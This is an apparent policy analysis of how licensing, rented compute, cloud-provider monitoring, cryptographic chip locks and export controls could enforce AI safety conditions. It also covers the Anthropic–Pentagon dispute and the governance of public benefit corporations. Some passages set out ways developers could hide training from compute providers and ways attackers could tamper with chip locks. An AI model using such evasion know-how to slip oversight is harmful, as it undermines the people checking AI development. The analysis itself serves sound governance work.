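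A developer could also move its training abroad. It would infringe an American patent on a training method only if it carried out every step in the United States. A patent on a whole system can apply even when part of the system is abroad. In *NTP v. Research In Motion* (2005), part of the BlackBerry email system was in Canada, but the Federal Circuit held that customers used the system in the United States because they controlled it and benefited from it there. The court rejected the claim that customers had also infringed NTP's method patents. If engineers in San Francisco ran a training job in a foreign data centre, a patent on the training system might still apply, so an intermediary would want its patents to cover the system as well as the method.

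A contract does not have this limit. If a developer promised to follow the safety conditions wherever it trained, ignoring them in Abu Dhabi would break that promise just as ignoring them in Texas would, although the intermediary might have to claim damages to enforce it.

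## Does control of chips or computing power give a stronger hold than patents?

A company that rents out computing power can cut off a developer without going to court, leaving the developer to sue, whereas a patent owner that wants to stop a developer has to sue and persuade a judge that money would not be enough compensation.

In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, with about a day's notice, because of posts that encouraged violence. Parler asked a court to make Amazon restore the service, and a judge refused less than two weeks later. Parler came back in February with a smaller hosting company. A leading AI developer would find it much harder to move, because few companies have hundreds of thousands of suitable chips to spare. Renting out chips also avoids patent exhaustion, since the supplier never sells them.

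### SpaceX rents a data centre to Anthropic

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the compute at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. The deal gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs, the chips that most AI models run on. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had built Colossus 1 to train its own model, Grok, and SpaceX had since bought xAI.

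SpaceX and Anthropic both had commercial reasons for the deal. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reports that Grok never had enough users to fill the data centre, and that SpaceX wanted a paying customer before it sold shares to the public. Anthropic had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in early 2026 they were growing at an annual rate of eightyfold. It immediately used the new capacity to let customers use Claude more heavily.

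Musk wrote that SpaceX would rent compute to AI companies that took the right steps to make AI good for humanity, but could "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". He also wrote that he had spent time with Anthropic's senior staff and was impressed, though he had called the company "evil" three months earlier. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes both posts.

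Taken at face value, this is very close to the forum proposal, with rented machines in place of a patent.

### Is the condition in the contract?

There is no public evidence that the condition is part of the contract. The press release did not mention it, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, could not establish whether the contract contained it. NDTV reported only that the contract "allegedly" did.

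Both companies have since described the deal to investors. In May SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either side could leave on 90 days' notice, in a passage that Willison reproduces. Anthropic filed its own *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, as it prepared to sell shares. By then the deal had grown. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, set the two accounts side by side:

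| | SpaceX's account, June 2026 | Anthropic's account, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expected in December |
| Total | About $44 billion to $46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End date | May 2029 | Some time in 2029 |
| First date for giving notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
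| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

Neither company mentions harm to humanity where it explains how the agreements can end. SpaceX did not publish the agreements, so the full text could contain such a clause. When the American securities regulator asked why it had not published them, SpaceX replied that they were ordinary business contracts and that it did not depend on them, since either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences".

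That right to end the deal makes a humanity clause mostly unnecessary. After the initial period, SpaceX can leave because Claude has done something terrible, because another customer will pay more, or for no reason. Musk gave a commercial reason for wanting this right. In late May he called the deal a 180-day lease and said SpaceX had asked for the short term in case compute became "super tight" and it needed the machines back, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

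A separate clause would matter most in an emergency, because ending an agreement by ordinary notice is slow. If Claude had caused a disaster in early December 2026, SpaceX could not have given notice until January, and the first agreement would have run until April. SpaceX might have been able to stop sooner on other grounds, such as illegal use, but neither company has described any.

### What is a competitor's judgement worth?

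Musk's test is a very weak safety condition because it is as vague as the forum proposal's duty to prioritise safety. Willison assumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm and calls this a new supply risk for Anthropic. NDTV speculated that Musk might use the clause against answers he considered "woke".

A developer that cannot tell what would trigger a condition does not know what safety work would help it comply. It would more likely try to stay friendly with Musk and find other suppliers. Requiring an outside evaluation costing $20 million a year would burden the developer far less than threatening to remove a whole data centre, but would probably produce more safety.

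Musk also has a conflict of interest, since Grok competes with Claude. SpaceX could cut Anthropic off to help Grok and say that it was protecting humanity, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether that was true. It could also ignore a real danger while Anthropic kept paying rent. Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) reported that Musk promised in July not to sabotage Anthropic, but a promise on social media is no more binding than the earlier threat. Gene Munster, an investor, gave the deal an 80 percent chance of lasting two years. He told Roytburg that the wording mattered less than "who's running the provision".

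Musk looked into Anthropic's safety work before he agreed to the lease. A supplier has the most influence before it signs a deal, and might get a developer to explain or improve its precautions. But Musk needed a tenant for an underused data centre, so it is hard to know whether he would have turned Anthropic away.

Taking back the machines might not stop the dangerous activity. Anthropic used Colossus 1 to serve more customers, so those customers would notice the loss first, while Anthropic could keep training its next model on machines from Google, Amazon or another supplier.

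### How much could a supplier ask for?

SpaceX has much more bargaining power than the owner of a chip link would. In November the investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that if new data centres became harder to build, SpaceX could cancel its agreements with Anthropic and offer new ones at two or three times the price. Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. Musk replied that either side can leave the agreements, and that SpaceX would earn less if compute became cheap, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026).

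If Anthropic really would pay double, SpaceX could keep its current price and ask for safety measures costing up to $3.1 billion a month. That is more than eighty times what the chip link in the earlier example was worth to its user, which was $450 million a year. But SpaceX would be giving up the same sum in cash, and its shareholders would want an explanation.

Losing the machines would certainly hurt Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half of all its spending on compute and infrastructure, but did not name the supplier. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX received almost exactly that sum from its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Anthropic has ordered much other capacity, but SpaceX could withdraw before much of it arrives. About $214 billion of Anthropic's commitments either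 depend on conditions, such as a supplier's ability to raise money, or can be ended early, and Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of this after September 2027.

The loss would hurt SpaceX too, because the same customer supplied 34.5 percent of its revenue in the third quarter. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting compute to the two companies. SpaceX and Anthropic may come to depend on each other even more. Musk said that month that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts, more than thirty times the capacity of Colossus 1 (IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026)).

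The threat's credibility depends on the market. SpaceX told the regulator that it could easily find other customers for the machines because compute was scarce. In a shortage, cutting off a developer costs the supplier little and hurts the developer badly. If compute became plentiful, the developer could move and the supplier would be left with idle chips. A patent owner's power also depends on the developer's next best alternative, but a compute supplier's power can change within months.

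The forum proposal's intermediary could hardly afford to become a supplier on this scale. Musk told a conference in November that SpaceX was getting $50 billion of revenue a year from an investment of $35 billion. A public benefit company that raised $35 billion would have investors who expected a similar return, and it would face the same temptation to take cash instead of requiring safety.

### What a compute provider can see

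Compute providers could also enforce rules set by others. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. Banks already do something similar when they check customers' identities and report suspicious payments.

Heim and colleagues propose that providers protect models from theft, keep records of their largest customers' use of compute, check what those customers report to the regulator, and limit or stop service to any customer that breaks the rules. A regulator would set the rules, so a provider like SpaceX could not invent its own definition of harm.

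Providers already have much of the information they would need. To bill a customer, a provider has to know who is paying, which chips they are using and for how long. It can also see how much power the chips draw and how much data they exchange, without reading the data. From this it can often tell what kind of work the customer is doing. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and constantly moves data between them, whereas a service for the public uses smaller groups of chips and its load varies with the time of day.

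The provider can also estimate the size of a training run:

operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of the peak actually used

If each of Colossus 1's 220,000 chips could do 10^15 operations a second, and a training run used 40 percent of that capacity, the run would perform about 7.6 × 10^24 operations a day. It would take about two weeks to pass 10^26 operations, the size at which California's 2025 law starts to apply.

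The provider normally cannot see the customer's code, its data or how its model behaves. Customers insist on this privacy, and Heim and colleagues want to preserve it. So a provider could enforce a ban on training runs above a certain size, but could not tell whether a model had passed a safety test or whether a job labelled as safety research really was safety research. It also could not apply Musk's test on its own, because billing records do not show whether a model is harming anyone.

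In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli military after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. It could act quickly, but it needed journalists to tell it how the unit was using its services.

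A developer could also make its training harder to recognise. It might split a run between two providers so that each saw only half, although a regulator with both sets of records could combine them. Some newer kinds of training are already hard to recognise because the model learns by writing many attempted answers and getting feedback on them, and much of that work looks like serving customers.

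The providers also have conflicts of interest. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each might have to report a company in which it holds a stake. Google also trains its own models in its own data centres, so no outside provider could cut it off.

### A chip that runs out of permission

Offline licensing would work even in a data centre that the developer owns, because the lock is inside the chip. In the most developed version, the chip can do only as much computation as a licensing authority has approved. The authority could be a regulator, or a private licensor such as the intermediary. The process has six steps:

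1. The chip generates a fresh random number.
2. The developer sends this number to the authority and asks for a certain amount of computation.
3. If the authority agrees, it writes a permission containing the number and the approved amount, and signs it with a secret cryptographic key.
4. The developer loads the permission onto the chip. The chip uses a matching public key to confirm that the signature is genuine, and checks that the number is the one it generated.
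5. The chip adds the approved amount to a counter and starts work.
6. The counter goes down as the chip computes. At zero the chip stops, and it needs a new permission to continue.

The developer cannot use a permission twice, because the chip generates a different random number each time and the old permission will not match it. The public key can only check signatures, so a developer that extracted it from the chip still could not sign its own permissions. The chip also needs no internet connection, because an engineer could carry the permission into the building on a memory stick.

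A chip averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second would use up a permission for 10^21 operations in about 29 days. The authority could therefore have an auditor check every month whether the developer had kept its safety conditions, and sign the next permission only if it had. This would make the threat of termination much more believable, because the chips would stop unless the authority signed a new permission.

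The amount in each permission would need careful thought, because a developer with a month's supply could carry on for up to a month after a breach. A day's supply would let the authority react much faster, but a fault in its own office could then shut down every developer within a day.

A simple counter also cannot distinguish between kinds of work. Once the permission runs out, the chip stops running existing models for customers as well as training new ones, so the authority could not suspend only new training runs.

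### What exists and what is still on paper

James Petrie designed a version of offline licensing that might work on existing chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) would add the lock through an update to the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip's basic functions. The chip would need three security features:

- It runs only firmware that its maker has signed, so the owner cannot install a version without the lock.
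- It refuses to go back to older firmware from before the lock existed.
- It has protected memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, so the owner cannot reset the counter by restarting the chip.

According to Petrie, public documents suggest that NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has all three features, and chips with these features could support offline licensing within a year. That is an estimate of the engineering time and assumes the chip maker wants to do it. Adding the lock to chips that customers already own would also be hard, because a developer with 100,000 unlocked chips could decline the update.

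No lock can rule out tampering. Petrie's later proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), would make tampering take more work by building into each chip thousands of small security blocks that each check the permission independently. If a chip had 1,000 blocks that each controlled an equal share of its processing, an attacker who disabled one would gain only a thousandth of the chip's power. The blocks use standard circuit components, so a factory could make them with existing methods, but the chip maker would have to include them in a new design.

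*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design. The AI chip would be paired with a second processor that monitors its work and enforces rules, both in a tamper-resistant casing. Unlike a simple counter, the second processor could in principle tell training from serving. It could block a training run above an agreed size, or let a model serve the public only after it had passed an evaluation. It could also confirm, without revealing the model or its data, that the developer had followed a rule. This would be ideal for a safety licensor, because the chip itself would supply the evidence that Anthropic was reluctant to let METR publish.

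Only some of the parts exist. Chips that check signed firmware are common, and Intel has sold server processors whose extra features stay locked until the customer buys a digital certificate. But no leading AI chip is publicly known to include offline licensing, and the security blocks and the monitoring processor are still proposals. Writing rules for the monitoring processor may be as hard as building it, because someone has to define a training run as a test that a machine can apply to unfamiliar software.

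New hardware would take years to have much effect, because a chip takes several years to design and the unlocked chips already in use would keep working. If locked chips went on sale in three years and the world's stock of AI compute then doubled every year, unlocked chips would still supply half of it four years from now and a quarter five years from now.

### Security, privacy and power

NVIDIA, the company best placed to build such a lock, has publicly refused. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that hackers or hostile governments could discover how a built-in way to disable chips worked and use it against hospitals, banks and other users. As a warning he cited the Clipper chip, which the American government promoted in the 1990s for encrypting phone calls. The government would have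 been able to obtain the keys, and researchers found flaws in the design. Reber did not object to optional software that the owner controls, such as a service for finding a lost phone.

Some of this does not apply to offline licensing. Reber wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", but Petrie and colleagues propose to publish the full design of the monitoring processor so that anyone can look for flaws. Offline licensing also does not rely on a shutdown command, so hackers have no command to fake. If they stole the authority's signing key, they could authorise chips that should not be authorised, but they could not use the key to switch off other people's chips.

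The rest of Reber's objection still holds. One design flaw could affect millions of identical chips at once, and an attack that disabled the licensing authority would stop chips worldwide as their permissions ran out. The authority could reduce this danger by letting users such as hospitals keep a reserve of permissions, but then it could not stop those users quickly.

In 2021 NVIDIA designed a graphics card for gamers, the RTX 3060, to run at about half speed if it detected that the owner was using it to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. NVIDIA wanted to stop miners from buying up all the cards. Within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit. So the company can restrict what its chips are used for when it has a commercial reason, but the episode also supports Reber's point that these systems go wrong.

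A developer's privacy depends on how much information the lock needs. With a simple counter, the authority learns only which chip a request comes from and how much computation is requested, though a competitor would still like to know the amount. The monitoring processor would have access to the model and its data, the most valuable secrets a developer has. Its designers reply that it would reveal only whether the developer had followed the rules. The developer would have to trust that claim, and publishing the design helps only if the developer can confirm that the chip in its data centre matches it.

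The most serious objection to a lock is that it would give enormous power to whoever signs the permissions. SpaceX can take back the machines it rents to Anthropic, but a licensing authority could stop every locked chip in the world. The authority might favour one developer, demand money or give in to political pressure.

Dividing the signing power among several bodies would help, but the number of signatures required matters. If a permission needs signatures from all five members of a group, any one of them can shut a developer down by refusing. If it needs only one, the developer can shop around for the most lenient member, and all five have to refuse to stop it. If it needs three, it takes three refusals to stop a developer and three signatures to let a dangerous one continue. The developer would also want published reasons for a refusal, a quick appeal, and temporary permissions to keep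 serving its existing customers during the appeal.

An intermediary with no factory might still get a lock built by licensing its chip link only to manufacturers that fitted one, much as the DVD licensors made electronics companies follow their design rules. The lock would keep working after the chip's sale had exhausted the patent. But the manufacturer would have to weigh the value of the link against the customers it might lose because of the lock. If it made a profit of $20,000 on each chip, and the link let it charge $1,000 more, its total profit would rise only if the lock drove away fewer than about one buyer in twenty.

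## Can governments use the same lever, or take it away?

A government could require every chip maker to fit a lock, so that none would lose customers to a rival that left it out. No government has done this. But the United States has long demanded promises from companies in return for American technology, and it has punished a company that tried to set terms for the government.

### What ASML promised for American research

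The most advanced AI chips depend on machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuits, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of these machines. Much of the early research on EUV took place at Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley, three laboratories that belong to the US Energy Department.

In March 1997 a group of American chip companies, led by Intel and including Motorola and AMD, signed a research agreement with the laboratories, as Schacht and McLoughlin (1998) explain in *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*. The companies worked through a jointly owned body, EUV LLC, and put in about $250 million. EUV LLC got the right to license the results to the firms that would build the machines. It was an intermediary much like the one in the forum proposal, except that its owners wanted to buy the finished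 machines and had no reason to hold the technology back.

Nikon and Canon, the two big Japanese makers of such machines, stayed out because the US government did not want to give them publicly developed technology. ASML was allowed to join, and Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999) reported its contract in June 1999. According to an *EE Times* report quoted in the forum thread *Dutch Align with US Export Controls on Some ASML Chip Tools*, if EUV proved viable, ASML would build an American factory similar to its Dutch one, and would also set up an American research centre.

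ASML made another promise in 2001, when it bought Silicon Valley Group, an American rival. The US government was worried about Silicon Valley Group's subsidiary Tinsley Laboratories, which had valuable lens-polishing technology. ASML agreed to make a "good faith effort" to sell Tinsley within six months.

ASML did sell Tinsley, to an American optics company. Whether it kept the promise about the factory is less clear. ASML makes important parts of its EUV machines in Connecticut, at a plant it acquired with Silicon Valley Group, and their light sources in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013. But it assembles the finished machines in the Netherlands. There seems to be no public audit of the promises, and ASML could argue that buying American plants was as good as building one.

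The promise about the factory was also hard to enforce because it depended on EUV working, and chip makers didn't begin mass production with EUV until about 2019. By then ASML was the only supplier, so Washington could not threaten to give the technology to someone else.

American influence over ASML now comes mostly from parts and diplomacy. ASML reportedly makes only 15 percent of its EUV machines in-house, according to CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, and some of its suppliers are American. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government did not renew a licence to ship an EUV machine to China. An intermediary should therefore set conditions it can enforce by withholding further supplies, because a promise, such as one about a distant factory, is hard to enforce once the recipient has the technology.

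### Security conditions on exported chips

With an export licence, the government forbids the export of a chip by law and then permits it on conditions. Unlike a patent holder granting a licence, the government owns no rights in the chip.

The most ambitious American scheme was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and some other buyers, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains. Large cloud companies could get a general authorisation for their foreign data centres if they kept at least three-quarters of their AI compute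 in the United States and allied countries and met standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting.

The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. This control applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not to models whose weights anyone could download. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so the government wanted companies to store the weights securely and get permission before sending them to most countries.

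Companies never had to comply with most of this. They had 120 days to prepare, according to Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). On 13 May 2025, two days before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, ending the conditions after four months. It said the rule burdened American companies and offended friendly countries. A private licence would at least survive a change of administration, because it is a contract.

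The Trump administration has since set its own conditions. In January 2026 it began to review sales of NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, where previously it had presumed it would refuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an exporter to certify that the sale won't delay any American customer's order. It also limits the computing power an exporter can send to China in each product to half of what it has sold to American customers in that product. If NVIDIA had sold a million H200s to American customers, it could sell up to 500,000 to China.

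No military user may buy the chips or rent access to them. A Chinese cloud company must screen its customers, and it needs the bureau's agreement to pass on weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application. A patent owner could not impose these conditions with a patent alone, because an authorised sale would exhaust the patent rights in the chips. Export restrictions still apply after the sale, and here they also cover the models that customers train on the chips.

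The government also takes a share of the money through a 25 percent tariff, which President Trump signed the day before the rule took effect, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States for testing before they go to China, so the government can collect the tariff there. This avoids the US constitution's ban on taxing exports.

The main published terms for chip sales to the Gulf date from 2025. That November, the Commerce Department allowed G42, from the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, from Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements, which it did not publish in detail. Earlier that year, the Emirates had promised to finance American data centres at least as large as the ones it was building at home.

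| Kind of condition | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Gulf sales, 2025 | China sales, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Secure data centres and secure storage of model weights | Security and reporting requirements | No military users, screening of customers, limits on passing on model weights |
| Supply and revenue | Limits on how much compute companies could place abroad | Investment in American data centres | American customers first, a cap on volume, a 25 percent tariff |
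| Safety testing of models | None | None made public | None |

### Could an export licence require safety tests?

None of these published terms requires anyone to test whether a model is safe or aligned. An individual export licence could contain such a term, since American law keeps those licences confidential, but there is no public evidence that any does. The bureau's announcement of the China rule mentions independent testing of "performance and security", but the rule itself only requires a laboratory to confirm facts about the chips, such as their processing speed and memory bandwidth.

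The rules for that laboratory would suit a safety licence well, and the government could set similar ones for the people who evaluate models. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the exporter or the buyer. It chooses which chips to sample, and the bureau can disqualify it at any time.

But a laboratory tests the chips before they leave, whereas the buyer trains its models afterwards. If a buyer skipped a safety test, the government could refuse its next order or prosecute, but the chips it already had would keep working unless they used offline licensing.

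A safety condition on exports would also miss most training by American developers, because they train mainly at home, where they need no export licence for their chips. A licence could require safety tests at a data centre in Abu Dhabi, but a developer could avoid them by training in Texas. Governments would need a different law to cover training at home.

The government's bargaining power, like a patent owner's, depends on the buyer's next best alternative. When the China rule appeared, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had claimed China was "rejecting" the H200. A country that wants to build up its own chip industry may refuse even terms that require no safety work.

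China also requires licences to export some AI technologies. In 2020 it added personalised recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports, while the Trump administration was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app, TikTok. ByteDance then needed the Chinese government's permission to include the app's recommendation algorithm in a sale.

Controls like these could also block an intermediary that licensed a manufacturer to make its chip link. Either government could stop the manufacturer from supplying a developer abroad, however careful the developer was. The American government can act even earlier. If a defence agency thinks an invention is too sensitive to publish, the patent office can order the inventor to keep it secret and withhold the patent for as long as the order lasts.

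### Anthropic's two restrictions

In 2026 the Pentagon showed how a government may respond when a private company sets conditions on the government's use of a technology. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms for military users were an ethical licence, like the Broad Institute's. They were looser than Anthropic's ordinary ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

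The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could neither see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do nor switch off a model after delivering it. The Pentagon did not object at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

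That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons on its own, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions.

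Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the same time. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". Anthropic lost a customer by refusing, but the Pentagon still had a leading AI model to use.

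### Two courts, two definitions of a risk

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two different courts.

The law at issue in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The government had based its whole case for the designation on a four-page memo, in which it suggested that Claude might contain hidden backdoors. By the time of the ruling, it had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". Other agencies were still working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

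Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising the government, in breach of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Lin also found that they had denied the company a fair chance to respond. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier, but held that it had unlawfully gone much further.

In September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The law in that case is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to disrupt or deny its use. The majority held that this does not require a bad motive. It pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had sometimes blocked government users' requests, and that a contract dispute had left the Pentagon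 unsure whether it could rely on Claude in a military operation overseas. It rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

Lin's account makes some of this evidence look weak. The refusals at one health agency happened because it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. An Anthropic executive had raised a question about the operation with a contractor, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. These facts make sabotage very unlikely, but under the appeals court's reading, the law does not require sabotage.

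The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's definition makes a contractor a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon finds unreasonable, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case.

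The appeals court received fifteen outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government, from a fellow of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. The institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or set conditions on critical technology "can create an operational risk even without an intent to sabotage". This is a reasonable worry for an army at war. It would justify buying from someone else, but it does not obviously justify the ban on all business with military contractors, which Lin found unlawful.

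On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or the full appeals court. It argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse thinks a rehearing by the full court is likely, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

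### When the licensee is a company

Neither ruling stops the owner of a technology from setting safety conditions for a private AI developer. The supply-chain laws cover what the government buys, and the intermediary would not sell anything to the government.

But its licensees would, since several leading developers sell models to the Pentagon. The law that the appeals court applied covers "any person" who might deny the use of a product the government relies on, and the majority took "deny" to mean simply declining to grant or allow something. An intermediary that could suspend a developer's training runs, or let the permissions on the developer's locked chips lapse, might fit that definition. The Pentagon could then refuse the developer's models until the developer ended its link to the intermediary. No court has extended the law this far, and a patent licence is more remote from a military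 system than the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude.

Even so, the possibility would make developers warier of signing. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions. If a developer thought the safety licence created a 10 percent chance of losing $2 billion in sales, that risk would add $200 million to the expected cost of the conditions, in an example where the chip link is worth only $450 million a year.

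The risk depends mainly on what the licence requires. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI services contract must permit "any lawful use". A developer that had accepted a ban on autonomous weapons from the intermediary could not honestly sign such a contract. It could sign if the licence required only outside audits, incident reports and a minimum amount of safety research, because none of these limits what the military does with the model. The forum proposal includes safety work but no limits on use, so it would avoid the worst of this conflict. A required pause would be more difficult because it could delay a model the military was waiting for.

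The intermediary could reduce the risk further by promising never to disable a model that the government already uses, and by exempting work done for the government. It would lose little bargaining power, because a patent owner cannot block the government's own use of an invention. The exemption would need limits, because developers often build military and commercial products from the same underlying model, and a developer might call its main training run government work. The licence could exempt only training runs that the government orders and pays for. Even then, some of the most dangerous models might be exempt from the safety conditions.

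An intermediary that angered the government would be in a weaker position than Anthropic, which could afford two lawsuits at once and won a temporary court order in California within a month. The California ruling would help the intermediary if officials attacked it for its public views, but would help much less if they objected only to its terms. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so neither court had to decide whether the government can force a company to supply its technology without the safety terms.

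## What would keep the intermediary to its purpose?

An intermediary that stood up to the government might still give up its safety conditions for money. The forum proposal would reserve a board seat for a renowned expert on AI safety, to prevent the drift towards profit that its author believes happened at OpenAI.

The expert could read the company's records, question its managers and resign in public, but boards decide by majority, so the other directors could outvote the expert. If a developer offered to double its royalty in return for waiving an outside evaluation, four directors on a seven-member board could accept over the expert's objection. Shareholders could also replace the expert with a more agreeable one at the next election, unless someone else had the right to fill the seat.

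Even a majority of the board may not get its way. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Staff revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, had led them to act. The intermediary would have fewer staff to revolt, but its investors could apply similar pressure.

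### What Delaware law requires

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, and the intermediary would probably be one too. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires such a company to name a specific public benefit in its charter. The company's directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people it materially affects.

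The law does not rank these three interests. A director meets the duty to balance them if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that waived an evaluation because the company needed cash would easily meet this standard.

A narrow purpose would help a little. Dammann, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Engadget (*Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*) that a company devoted to a very broad public good can defend every decision. The intermediary's charter could instead commit it to licensing inventions only on published safety conditions. But shareholders can amend a charter. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's charter originally promised the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later its "long term benefit". Until 2020, Delaware generally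 required a two-thirds vote before a company could drop its public benefit status. Now a simple majority of the shares is enough, unless the charter requires a larger one.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the company. If it is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. Someone harmed by an AI model could not sue, and neither could the university or a safety expert on the board who owned no shares. But a developer could easily buy $2 million of shares in a listed intermediary and sue, claiming that the board had ignored the interests of those it affected, including developers.

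The company must also report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders. The intermediary's founders could write stricter requirements into the charter, such as an annual public report and certification by an outside body.

### The foundation that controls OpenAI

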